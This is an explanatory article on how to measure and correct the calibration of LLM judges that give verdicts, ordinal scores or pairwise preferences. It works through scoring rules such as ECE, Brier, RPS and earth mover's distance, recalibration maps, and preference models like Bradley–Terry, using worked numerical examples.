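# Calibration of LLM judges that give verdicts, scores or preferences

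## What LLM judges report and what calibration means

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that evaluates text, usually written by another language model. Developers use judges because human evaluation is slow and expensive, and because a program cannot check open-ended answers against an answer key. The results help them rank models, filter training data, and sometimes decide which outputs a person still needs to read. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the practice in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They compared the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4 with about 3,000 expert votes and 3,000 votes from the public. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

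An agreement rate measures a judge's average performance, so a user can't tell from it how far to rely on a particular judgement. For that, the judge has to supply a number with each judgement, and someone has to check that these numbers match the facts they are supposed to reflect. Calibration, in its most common sense, is this match.

### One question, three formats

Suppose someone asks a chatbot why salt melts ice on a road. Answer A explains in two sentences that dissolved salt lowers the freezing point of water. Answer B gives the same explanation over five paragraphs and adds advice on winter driving.

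An LLM judge can report a verdict, a score or a preference. If a developer asks whether answer A is correct, the judge might return a verdict of "correct" with 80% confidence. If the developer asks for a helpfulness rating from 1 to 5, it might return a 4. This score is ordinal, which means that a 4 is better than a 3, but the steps between scores are not necessarily equal. If the prompt contains answers A and B and asks which is better, the judge might return a pairwise preference for A. Some pairwise prompts also allow a tie.

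*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists scoring, pairwise comparison and reference-guided grading among the common formats, as Zheng and colleagues did three years earlier. In reference-guided grading, the prompt includes a model solution, but the output is still a verdict, a score or a preference. Pairwise comparison scales poorly, since ten systems make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Single scores scale better, but Zheng and colleagues warn that they can miss small differences between answers and are likely to shift if the judge model changes.

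The verdict, score and preference also concern different things. Whether answer A is correct depends on the chemistry of salt water. A rating of 4 should match the ratings people would give, and readers may disagree about whether they prefer A or B. Calibration is easiest to define for the verdict, because a verdict is either right or wrong.

### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

The standard definition in machine learning comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a study of image and document classifiers. If a classifier attaches a confidence of 0.8 to each of 100 predictions, about 80 of them should be correct. In symbols, for every confidence level p between 0 and 1:

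P(prediction is correct | confidence = p) = p

This is a property of a collection of predictions. One wrong verdict at 80% confidence proves nothing, and checking the property takes many verdicts with a trustworthy label for each. Imagine a judge that has given 200 verdicts on answers that experts have also marked:

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
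| 0.60 | 40 | 22 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 | 60 | 42 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

This judge is overconfident at every level, and most of all where it reports near-certainty. The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the table to one number. Take the gap in each row, ignoring its sign, weight it by the row's share of all verdicts, and add up:

ECE = (40/200 × 0.05) + (60/200 × 0.10) + (100/200 × 0.15) = 0.010 + 0.030 + 0.075 = 0.115

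Stated confidence therefore differs from observed accuracy by 11.5 percentage points on average. Real confidences seldom take only three values, so researchers group them into bins, often ten, and compare mean confidence with accuracy in each bin.

Accuracy and discrimination are separate from calibration. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right, regardless of confidence. The judge in the table got 144 of 200 right, or 72%. Discrimination is the degree to which right verdicts have higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The judge's AUROC is 0.62.

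A judge can easily have one of these properties without the others. Suppose the same judge attached a confidence of 0.72 to every verdict. Its ECE would drop to zero and its accuracy would stay at 72%, but its AUROC would be 0.5, and nobody could use its confidence to pick out verdicts for a human to review. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) gives the extreme case of a system that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions, always reports 50%, and so has a perfect ECE. If the three confidence levels in the table were instead changed to 0.55, 0.70 and 0.80, the ECE on these 200 verdicts would again be zero. The AUROC would stay at 0.62 because the order of the verdicts would not change, so the judge would be no better at separating its right verdicts from its wrong ones.

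For this reason, many papers report AUROC next to ECE, or add the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between a stated probability and the 0-or-1 outcome. The ranked probability score is a similar measure for ordered scales.

Errors can also cancel inside an ECE bin. If half the verdicts in a bin have confidence 0.7 and are right 90% of the time, and the other half have confidence 0.9 and are right 70% of the time, the bin shows no gap because its average confidence and its accuracy are both 80%. Papers calculate ECE differently, so values from two papers are comparable only if their methods match. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, put an equal number of predictions in each bin, and Tian and colleagues describe averaging squared gaps.

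The labels also need checking because they sometimes come from another LLM judge. *Influences on LLM Calibration* (Xia, Luz de Araujo et al., 2025) used a judge model, Prometheus, to decide whether each answer matched the reference, then measured the calibration of twelve other models against those decisions. Any mistakes Prometheus made therefore affect the calibration figures.

Model developers rarely publish calibration figures. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviewed the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them. Anyone who wants to know how well a judge is calibrated will probably have to measure it themselves.

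### Where the confidence number comes from

A verdict doesn't come with a confidence number, and the simplest way to get one is to ask the judge to write it as part of its answer. This is called verbalized confidence. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) asks for "True" or "False" followed by a confidence from 0 to 100, with a prompt that defines 95 and above as absolute certainty and 45 to 54 as mixed evidence. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) asks whether a student's answer satisfies an item on a marking scheme and requests a confidence from 1 to 10. It then subtracts 1 and divides by 9, so an 8 becomes 0.78. Verbalized confidence takes one call to the model and needs only its text output, so it is available for every judge, but the number depends on how the prompt words the request.

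Researchers can also measure a judge's confidence without asking the judge to state it. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. The probability of the token that carries the verdict can serve as the confidence. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues add up the probabilities of all spellings of "yes", or of "no", among the twenty most likely tokens. For a pairwise judge, Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, convert the model's raw scores for the tokens "A" and "B" into two probabilities that sum to one, and use the larger as the confidence.

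This also takes a single call, but the software has to expose the probabilities. Anyone running an open-weight model can get them. Commercial services are less dependable, according to Hsiao's survey of models released up to March 2026. Anthropic's Claude models have never returned token probabilities. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did, but Gemini 3.0 Pro does not. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 return probabilities for up to twenty candidate tokens per position, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return at most five, and only in some configurations. With a limit of five, a judge that scores from 1 to 10 can return probabilities for at most half of the possible scores.

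Repeated sampling, also called self-consistency, needs only the judge's text output, like verbalized confidence, but requires more calls. The researcher puts the same question to the judge several times, with some randomness in the output, and uses the majority verdict's share of the votes as the confidence. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues make five calls per item, and Tian, Han and colleagues make ten. With five calls and two possible verdicts, the confidence can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0. Vote shares measure how consistent the judge is, so a judge that makes the same mistake every time gets a confidence of 1.0.

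Many of these methods come from work on question answering, where a model assesses its own answers. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues had models propose an answer, asked them whether it was true or false, and took the probability of the "True" option as the confidence. This measure, which they called P(True), is in effect a verdict with a token probability. A year later Tian and colleagues found that chat models' verbalized confidence was often better calibrated than the models' own probabilities. Many commercial models did not reveal token probabilities, so the team estimated them from ten samples per question. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-4's ECE was 0.024 with verbalized confidence and 0.078 with the sampling estimate.

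Later work does not clearly favor any of the three methods. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares them on 50 difficult science questions. Repeated sampling had the highest rank correlation with correctness (0.31, against 0.21 for verbalized confidence and 0.19 for P(True)), but verbalized confidence was better for choosing which questions to skip. With so few questions, all the differences were within the margin of error.

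Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, give a reason to distrust such comparisons more generally. They held each model's answer fixed and measured its token probability after different preceding text. The average rose from 0.149 after a bare question to 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, this change alone reversed which signal had the lower ECE. Their models were answering questions rather than judging, but a judge's token probability also depends on the text before it, so a reported figure means little unless the prompt is reported too.

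### Three recalibration maps

If a judge's numbers are systematically off, a recalibration map can correct them. The map is a function of the raw number, fitted on a labelled sample. Two of the standard maps work on the logit of a probability, z = ln(p / (1 − p)), which takes values between 0 and 1 to the whole number line. A probability of 0.5 has a logit of 0, and 0.95 has a logit of about 2.94. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts a logit back into a probability.

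Temperature scaling divides the logit by a constant T:

q = σ(z / T)

A T above 1 moves every probability towards 0.5, and a T below 1 moves it away. With T = 2, the confidence levels in the table become 0.55, 0.67 and 0.81, and the ECE falls from 0.115 to about 0.017. Researchers pick the T that makes the observed labels most probable. When there are more than two options, dividing each option's logit by the same T leaves the most probable option unchanged, so accuracy does not change. Guo and colleagues found this one-parameter correction surprisingly effective, with one image classifier's ECE falling from 16.5% to 1.3%. Kadavath and colleagues later found that a T of 2.5 largely corrected a language model that had looked badly calibrated after training on human feedback.

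Temperature scaling cannot move a probability across 0.5. If the verdicts at 0.60 had been right only 45% of the time, no value of T would have produced the correct figure. Platt scaling adds an intercept, which can:

q = σ(a·z + b)

Setting a = 1/T and b = 0 gives temperature scaling. The effect of the intercept b depends on which probability goes into the formula. If p is the judge's confidence in its own verdict, a negative b lowers confidence in every verdict. If p is the probability that the answer under review is correct, a negative b makes the judge stricter by lowering its confidence in "correct" verdicts and raising it in "incorrect" ones. Xia and colleagues also use the name "Platt scaling", but they apply the formula to the probability itself instead of its logit, which gives a differently shaped curve.

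Isotonic regression fits the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error on the labelled sample, rather than a curve with a fixed formula. For the table it would return 0.55, 0.70 and 0.80. If the verdicts at 0.80 had been right 45 times out of 60 and those at 0.95 only 72 times out of 100, accuracy would have fallen as confidence rose, and isotonic regression would have merged the two groups at 117/160, or 0.73. It can follow shapes that the other maps cannot, but it has more values to estimate and can fit noise when labels are few. On the image classifier above it reached an ECE of 5.0%, much worse than temperature scaling, although it did better on some of the text datasets.

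All of these maps assume that the labelled sample resembles the items the judge will evaluate later. A map fitted on easy questions may be wrong for hard ones.

### Three uses of the word

So far, calibration has meant that a judge's reported confidence matches its accuracy, so the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. Papers on LLM judges also use the word for two other tasks.

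One meaning of calibration is adjusting a judge's scores to match the human scale. For example, a judge may give an average of 4.2 to answers that human raters put at 3.5, and a researcher may fit a function that converts the judge's scores to the raters' scale. After the correction, a 4 from the judge may mean what it means to the raters, but the judge still doesn't indicate how sure it is.

The other is correcting an average for the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge passes 70 out of 100 answers, and a check shows that it passed 15 bad answers and failed 5 good ones. The true pass rate is 70 − 15 + 5 = 60%. A researcher can estimate how often the judge makes each kind of mistake from a labelled sample, then correct the pass rate without changing any individual verdict.

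Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense connect this with the first sense when they argue that a miscalibrated judge biases rankings and win rates. Miscalibration can have this effect, but it doesn't always. If the judge had passed 15 bad answers and failed 15 good ones, 30 of its 100 verdicts would have been wrong, but its pass rate would have been exactly right, however inflated its confidence.

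## What each kind of judgement should match

The calibration target is the event or distribution that a judge's number should match. For a verdict, the target is the probability that the verdict is right. For an ordinal score, it is the distribution of ratings that people would give, or the mean of that distribution if the judge returns only one score. For a pairwise preference, it is the probability that a person from a stated population prefers the first answer to the second. Testing a judge against the wrong target can produce a bad result for a good judge, so the choice of target comes before the choice of metric.

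### Verdicts and the Brier score

A verdict should match a single outcome. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) compares the judge's verdict on an answer with the label a human evaluator gives it. Both are either 0 or 1, and the verdict is right when they agree.

The label has to record the same event that the confidence refers to. "Incorrect, with 80% confidence" is equivalent to a 20% probability that the answer is correct. The 80% should be compared with a label for whether the verdict was right, and the 20% with a label for whether the answer was correct. A researcher who mixes up the two labels will get a very poor calibration figure even for an excellent judge.

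If r is the reported probability and y is 1 when the event occurs and 0 when it doesn't, the Brier score for one judgement is

(r − y)²

and the judge's overall score is the average. Lower is better. A right verdict at 80% confidence costs 0.04 and a wrong one costs 0.64.

The squaring matters because it makes the true probability the best report. Suppose the event has a true probability p. The expected score for reporting r is

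p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and the term before it is zero only when r equals p. When p = 0.7, the expected score is 0.21 for a report of 0.7, 0.25 for a report of 0.9, and 0.30 for a report of 1.0.

A scoring rule is strictly proper if reporting the true probability gives a better expected score than any other report. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the general theory and warn that some intuitively appealing rules lack this property. One is absolute error, |r − y|, where r is the reported probability and y is the outcome (0 or 1). If the true probability is 0.7, the expected error is 0.42 for a report of 0.7 but 0.30 for a report of 1.0, so training a judge to minimize absolute error would teach it to exaggerate its confidence.

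Accuracy has the milder defect of giving a correct verdict the same credit at 51% confidence as at 99%. Reporting confidence honestly therefore never gives a lower expected score than misreporting it, but often gives the same one. Gneiting and Raftery call such a rule proper but not strictly proper.

The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Like the Brier score, it is strictly proper, but it penalises confident mistakes much more heavily. A wrong verdict at 99% confidence gets a penalty of about 4.6, and one at 100% gets an infinite penalty. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), which uses both rules to train judges on preferences, therefore keeps every probability at least 0.001 away from 0 and 1 when computing the logarithmic score.

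When two judges both have an ECE of zero, the Brier score is lower for the one that separates its better verdicts from its worse ones. The imaginary judge with 144 right verdicts out of 200 has a Brier score of 0.207 with its confidence levels of 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95. If it reported 0.72 every time, the score would be 0.202. If it reported the observed shares of right verdicts, which are 0.55, 0.70 and 0.80, the score would be 0.193. ECE would be zero in both of these last two cases.

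A Brier score also depends on how predictable the outcomes are, through the term p(1 − p), so a judge that scores 0.19 on hard questions may be better calibrated than one that scores 0.10 on easy questions. Gneiting and Raftery note that two forecasters' scores are directly comparable only when both forecast exactly the same cases.

### Ordinal scores and the spread of ratings

Now suppose that ten readers rate the short answer about road salt for helpfulness. Three give it a 3, five give it a 4 and two give it a 5. Their ratings form the distribution (0, 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2) over the levels 1 to 5. In general, if m people rate an item,

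P(level k) = (number of people who chose k) / m

*Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) and *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) both use this distribution as the target for a judge. The second paper contrasts it with the usual practice of keeping only the most frequent rating. That practice would label the salt answer 4, although half of the readers chose a different rating.

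A judge can match a distribution of ratings only if it produces a distribution itself. Lyu and colleagues get one by rescaling the token probabilities for the allowed ratings so that they sum to one. One can also sample the judge repeatedly and use the share of samples at each rating. A judge that writes only "4" gives a point score, which is most naturally compared with the mean rating, 3.9 here.

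The mean doesn't show how much readers disagree. An answer that everyone rates 3 has the same mean as one that half of readers rate 1 and half rate 5. Taking the mean also treats every step on the scale as equally large, while the median depends only on the order of the levels. The best single guess is the median under absolute error and the mean under squared error.

A handful of ratings gives only a rough estimate of the population's distribution. With three raters, the observed share at each level can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Some noise remains even with large groups. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) used ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The paper split the labels for each of 3,113 sentence pairs into two halves of 50. The halves differed by 0.158 on a scale from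 0 (identical shares) to 2 (no overlap), so a judge that predicted the population perfectly would still seem to make some errors.

### The ranked probability score

The Brier score extends to several levels by adding up a squared error for each one:

Σ (pₖ − oₖ)²

Here pₖ is the forecast probability of level k, and oₖ is 1 for the observed level and 0 for the others. This multiclass version of the Brier score is strictly proper. However, as *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) explains, it ignores the order of the levels.

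Suppose a reader rates an answer 4. Forecast P gave levels 1 to 5 the probabilities (0, 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2), and forecast Q gave them (0.3, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.2). The only difference is that P puts 0.3 on level 3, next to the observed rating, while Q puts it on level 1. The multiclass Brier score is 0.3² + 0.5² + 0.2² = 0.38 for both. The logarithmic score is also the same for both, since it depends only on the probability given to the observed level, which is 0.5 in each forecast.

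The ranked probability score (RPS) tells them apart by using cumulative probabilities. Let F(k) be the forecast probability of a rating of k or lower, and let O(k) be 1 if the observed rating is k or lower and 0 otherwise. On a scale with K levels,

RPS = Σ (F(k) − O(k))², summed over k = 1, …, K − 1

| Rating of at most | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Forecast P | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
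| Forecast Q | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

For P, the RPS is 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.13. For Q, it is 0.3² + 0.3² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.31. Q's probability on level 1 counts at three cut-offs, while P's probability on level 3 counts at one.

Each column of the table is a yes-or-no forecast, such as "the rating will be 3 or lower", and the RPS is the sum of the Brier scores for these forecasts. The RPS is strictly proper because the best report at each cut-off is the true cumulative probability, and only the true distribution gives that probability at every cut-off.

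If the scale has only two levels, there is only one cut-off, and the RPS becomes (p₁ − o₁)², the ordinary Brier score for a verdict. The multiclass Brier formula gives twice that value because it counts the same error once for each outcome. Definitions of the RPS also differ. Lyu and colleagues use the plain sum, while *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score* (Haas, Killmaier and colleagues, 2026) divides it by K − 1 to keep the score between 0 and 1, which would turn 0.13 and 0.31 into 0.0325 and 0.0775.

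When readers disagree, even a perfect forecast has a positive RPS. Suppose P is the true distribution of readers' ratings, and the researcher scores the judge against one random reader at a time. A judge that reports P has an expected RPS of 0.37, while one that is certain of a 4, the most common rating, has an expected RPS of 0.50. The second judge could avoid 0.13 of its error by reporting P, and the remaining 0.37 comes from disagreement between readers.

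*Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2019) argues against the RPS and notes that strictly proper rules agree on the best possible forecast but can rank imperfect forecasts differently. For example, a third forecast for the answer that the reader rated 4, (0, 0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3), has an RPS of 0.18, which is better than Q's 0.31. But it gave the observed level less probability than Q did, so Q has the better Brier and logarithmic scores.

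The right ranking depends on how people will use the scores. If rating an answer 1 when its true rating is 4 does more harm than rating it 3, the RPS fits better. The RPS weights every cut-off equally, so a researcher who thinks the step from 1 to 2 matters more than the step from 4 to 5 would have to weight the terms differently. The score stays strictly proper with any positive weights.

### Earth mover's distance

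The RPS compares a forecast with one rating at a time. A researcher can use the earth mover's distance to compare two whole distributions, such as all the scores that a judge gave to a set of answers and all the scores that people gave. If the probabilities are pictured as piles of earth along the scale, the distance is the least work needed to turn one set of piles into the other, where work is the amount of earth multiplied by the number of steps it moves.

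Turning forecast Q into forecast P requires moving 0.3 of the probability from level 1 to level 3, so the distance is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. If the 0.3 had started at level 2, the distance would have been 0.3. When adjacent levels are one unit apart, the distance also equals the sum of the absolute differences between the two cumulative distributions, Σ |F(k) − G(k)|.

Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, use this distance to evaluate quantile matching, a method that moves a judge's scores onto the human scale. They prefer this distance to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a common measure of the difference between two distributions, because KL divergence ignores the order of the levels. KL divergence from P to Q is also infinite, because level 3 is quite likely under P but has zero probability under Q.

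A small earth mover's distance between a judge's scores and people's scores doesn't show that the individual scores are right. Suppose people rate one answer 2 and another 4, and a judge gives the first a 4 and the second a 2. Both sets contain one 2 and one 4, so the distance is zero, but each of the judge's scores is off by two levels. Subasic and colleagues therefore use the average absolute error on individual items as their main metric and also report the distance.

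The distance is also a poor scoring rule for single ratings. If P is the true distribution of ratings, a judge that reports P has an expected distance of 0.74 from one random reader's rating, but a judge that claims to be certain of a 4 has an expected distance of only 0.50. Exaggerating certainty therefore improves the expected score, as it does with absolute error. Gneiting and Raftery show that a related score with squared distances has the same flaw. To compare a judge's distribution for one answer with people's ratings of it, a researcher needs either many ratings of that answer or a strictly proper rule such as the RPS.

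### The majority's choice or one person's choice

Li and colleagues define the target for a pairwise judge as the probability that a randomly chosen annotator from a given population prefers one answer to the other. The population needs to be explicit because the probability may differ between groups. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of such a population, a chatbot's users in one region and licensed radiologists.

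Say that 60% of a population prefers answer A to answer B, and that a judge knows this and picks A. The confidence it should report depends on the label. If the label is the majority's choice, A is certain to match it and the judge should report 1.0. If the label is the choice of one random person, A matches it 60% of the time and the judge should report 0.6. The expected Brier scores reflect this:

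| Judge's confidence in A | Against the majority's choice | Against single votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

Each report scores better than the other only on its own target. Li and colleagues use the single-vote case to argue that a judge should report probabilities, because whenever people are split, reporting the true share has a better expected score than reporting 0 or 1 under any strictly proper scoring rule.

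Baan, Aziz and colleagues demonstrated the conflict on part of ChaosNLI in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022). They built an "oracle" whose probability for each label was the exact share of the 100 annotators who chose it. Its most likely label always matched the majority label, so its accuracy was 100%, but its average confidence was about 75%. Its ECE was therefore 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, an ordinary text classifier they had trained for the task.

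Temperature scaling then cut RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but the model's average distance from the annotators' distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Judged by ECE alone, the classifier would look almost perfectly calibrated and the oracle badly miscalibrated. ChaosNLI contains sentence pairs that had already divided annotators, so the effect is probably smaller on typical data. Baan and colleagues conclude that the majority label is a bad standard for calibration wherever people inherently disagree. That seems right if the user wants to know how people are divided. A developer who only needs to predict which answer would win a vote can still use the majority label.

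In practice, a "majority label" often comes from a few people, which produces a third target. If 60% of the population prefers A, the majority of a random panel will choose A with a probability of 0.65 for three people, 0.68 for five and about 0.98 for 101. Small panels therefore often disagree with large ones. Lyu and colleagues note that collecting 100 labels per item for ChaosNLI changed the majority label for 25% of the selected items from one source dataset and 32% of those from another.

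Taking the majority vote of human labels can also make a model look better without any change in its output. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared models' labels with those of three human coders. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was on average 0.08 higher with the coders' majority vote than with individual coders. Two studies of the same judge can therefore report different agreement just because one combined its human labels first.

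### The Bradley–Terry model

A researcher can estimate each pair's preference probability separately, but this takes many votes. The Bradley–Terry model needs fewer because it gives every competitor a single latent strength, s, and assumes that only the difference in strength matters:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

With π = eˢ, the same formula becomes π_A / (π_A + π_B), so π_A / π_B is the odds that A wins. The competitors can be individual answers or models on a leaderboard such as Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two chatbots' answers.

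A preference probability of 0.6 corresponds to odds of 1.5. If A beats B and B beats C, each with these odds, the model implies that A beats C with odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, or a probability of 0.69, even if nobody has compared A with C.

That inference fails when preferences are circular. Suppose a third of readers rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of readers then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of strengths can reproduce these preferences. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of votes on each pair gives all three answers the same strength and predicts 0.5 for every pair. The judge should match the preference probability itself, since the model is only an assumption about how the probabilities for different pairs are related. Li and colleagues avoid this assumption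 by having the judge predict each pair's probability directly.

The basic model has no room for ties, which are common when people compare chatbots. The simplest remedy is to count a tie as half a win for each side, but then a pair on which everyone declares a tie looks the same as one that splits readers down the middle. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, describe two extensions that give ties their own probability. In Davidson's version, from 1970, a parameter ν sets how common ties are:

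P(A preferred) = π_A / (π_A + π_B + ν√(π_A π_B))

P(tie) = ν√(π_A π_B) / (π_A + π_B + ν√(π_A π_B))

If two answers are equally strong and ν is 0.5, each wins 40% of the time and 20% of comparisons are ties. If π_A is four times π_B, A wins 67% of the time, B wins about 17%, and about 17% of comparisons are ties. A wins four times as often as B, as it would in the model without ties.

The Rao–Kupper version, from 1967, assumes that people declare a tie when the difference they perceive is below a threshold:

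P(A preferred) = π_A / (π_A + νπ_B)

P(B preferred) = π_B / (νπ_A + π_B)

The remaining probability goes to ties, and ν is at least 1 in this version. With ν = 1.5, equally strong answers again tie 20% of the time. But when π_A is four times π_B, A wins 73% of comparisons and B wins 14%, so A wins about five times as often as B. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) traces this difference to psychologist R. Duncan Luce's choice axiom, which requires the ratio of wins to equal the ratio of strengths. Rao and Kupper's model violates this axiom, unlike Davidson's.

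Both versions use one tie parameter for all pairs, which fits Chatbot Arena data poorly. Ameli and colleagues found errors of more than 10% on tie outcomes, and these fell by two orders of magnitude when they let the parameter vary between pairs of chatbots. A pairwise judge that can declare ties therefore needs a target with three probabilities, one for each response winning and one for a tie. The RPS applies because these outcomes have a natural order, with a tie between the two wins. *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2025) uses it to fit a Davidson-style model that combines a judge's repeated votes.

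### One format can have different targets

What a judgement should match depends on the question being asked as well as its format. Consider two solutions to a physics problem, where A has the right result and B is wrong but better written, and suppose that 70% of lay readers prefer B. A fully informed judge should give A a probability of 1.0 if the question is which solution is correct, but 0.3 if the question is which one a lay reader would choose. A judge that is calibrated for one question will be badly miscalibrated for the other, even though the prompts may be almost the same.

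Some benchmarks for pairwise judges test objective correctness, while others test taste. *JudgeBench* (2024) contains pairs from knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, labelled for objective correctness because crowd preferences are a poor guide to correctness on hard problems. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, built to exclude objective differences such as factual mistakes so that only taste remains. Models that did well on benchmarks with objective answers picked the preferred text only 52.7% of the time. A judge comparing two poems from this benchmark should give a preference probability.

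The benchmark described in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) keeps a pair only if at least two of three annotators agree on the preference and the two outputs' scores differ by a minimum margin. Each label therefore reflects agreement between annotators rather than a single vote, and many of the closest pairs are removed. A judge that correctly predicts how likely a random reader is to prefer each output will probably look underconfident on the remaining pairs.

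The other two formats are just as flexible:

| Format | If there is a correct answer | If it is a matter of taste |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Probability that the verdict is right | Share of people who would give the same verdict |
| Ordinal score | Probability that each level is the true one | Share of people who would choose each level |
| Pairwise preference | Probability that the chosen answer is the correct one | Share of people who would prefer it |

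Haas and colleagues give an example of each kind of ordinal scale. Age groups such as "child" and "teenager" divide up a quantity with a true value, whereas a doctor's prognosis is an assessment on which experts may disagree. For a verdict, the right-hand column applies to questions such as whether a comment is toxic. Guerdan and colleagues describe using a cut-off, often 50%, to turn the share of people who say "yes" into a label. They regard the choice of cut-off as a policy decision.

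The way researchers question raters can change that share. Guerdan and colleagues point out that a rater may find both "yes" and "no" reasonable but have to pick one. If 40% of raters accept only "yes", 30% accept only "no" and 30% accept either, the observed share of "yes" can be anything from 40% to 70%. They propose letting raters mark every option they find reasonable. In a test with five commercial models as judges of toxicity, the judge chosen by the standard method performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for this ambiguity.

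A report of 0.5 also means different things in the two columns. For the physics problem, it means the judge doesn't know which solution is correct. For two poems, it may mean that the judge knows readers are evenly split, or that it has no idea what readers think. Lail separates the two possibilities for the poems by treating the population's distribution as an unknown quantity. Extra labels can then reduce the judge's uncertainty about the distribution, but not the disagreement among people, which is a property of the item.

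Lail tested whether a judge's stated confidence tracks its lack of information, using GPT-5.6 Terra and 500 simulated three-sided dice with known biases. For each die, the model read a description, predicted the results of 100 rolls and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. When the description contained no information about the bias, the average confidence was 91 and the average error was 0.53, on a scale from 0 to 2. When the description revealed only that the die was weighted, the error was almost the same, at 0.54, but confidence fell to 0.4. With nearly complete information, the error was 0.007 and the confidence only 15. This was one model on an artificial task, but its stated confidence clearly did not track the accuracy of its predicted distributions.

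## Why a correction for one format can fail on another

Developers often want to convert one kind of judgement into another, for example by inferring preferences from a judge's calibrated scores or by correcting pairwise choices with a calibration map fitted on verdicts. These conversions can fail even when the original numbers are perfectly calibrated and labels are unlimited, because the target format depends on information that the original format doesn't provide. Each conversion works only if a further assumption supplies that information.

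### From scores to preferences

Suppose half the raters give answer X a 2 and half give it a 4, while half give answer Y a 1 and half give it a 3. A judge that reports these two distributions is perfectly calibrated on scores. The chance that a rater scores X above Y still depends on which raters gave which scores:

| Relation between a rater's two scores | Equally common pairs (X, Y) | Chance that X scores higher |
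|---|---|---|
| They rise together | (2, 1), (4, 3) | 1 |
| They are independent | (2, 1), (2, 3), (4, 1), (4, 3) | 0.75 |
| They move oppositely | (2, 3), (4, 1) | 0.5 |

The scores for X and Y rise and fall together if some raters are stricter than others, but move in opposite directions if the raters who like X's style dislike Y's. The mean scores are 3 and 2 in every case, so comparing means doesn't help either.

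Lu, Ding and Dasgupta (2015), in *Treatment effects on ordinal outcomes*, worked out how far the answer can vary. They were studying medical and educational treatments, where nobody can observe the same person both with and without the treatment. For each level j, let Δⱼ = P(X ≥ j) − P(Y ≥ j). The chance that X scores higher then lies between

max Δⱼ and 1 + min (Δⱼ − P(X = j))

For levels 1 to 4 in the example, Δⱼ is 0, 0.5, 0 and 0.5, which gives a range from 0.5 to 1. The range narrows to a single value if every rating of X is higher than every rating of Y. But preference judgements are most useful for answers of similar quality, whose ratings overlap.

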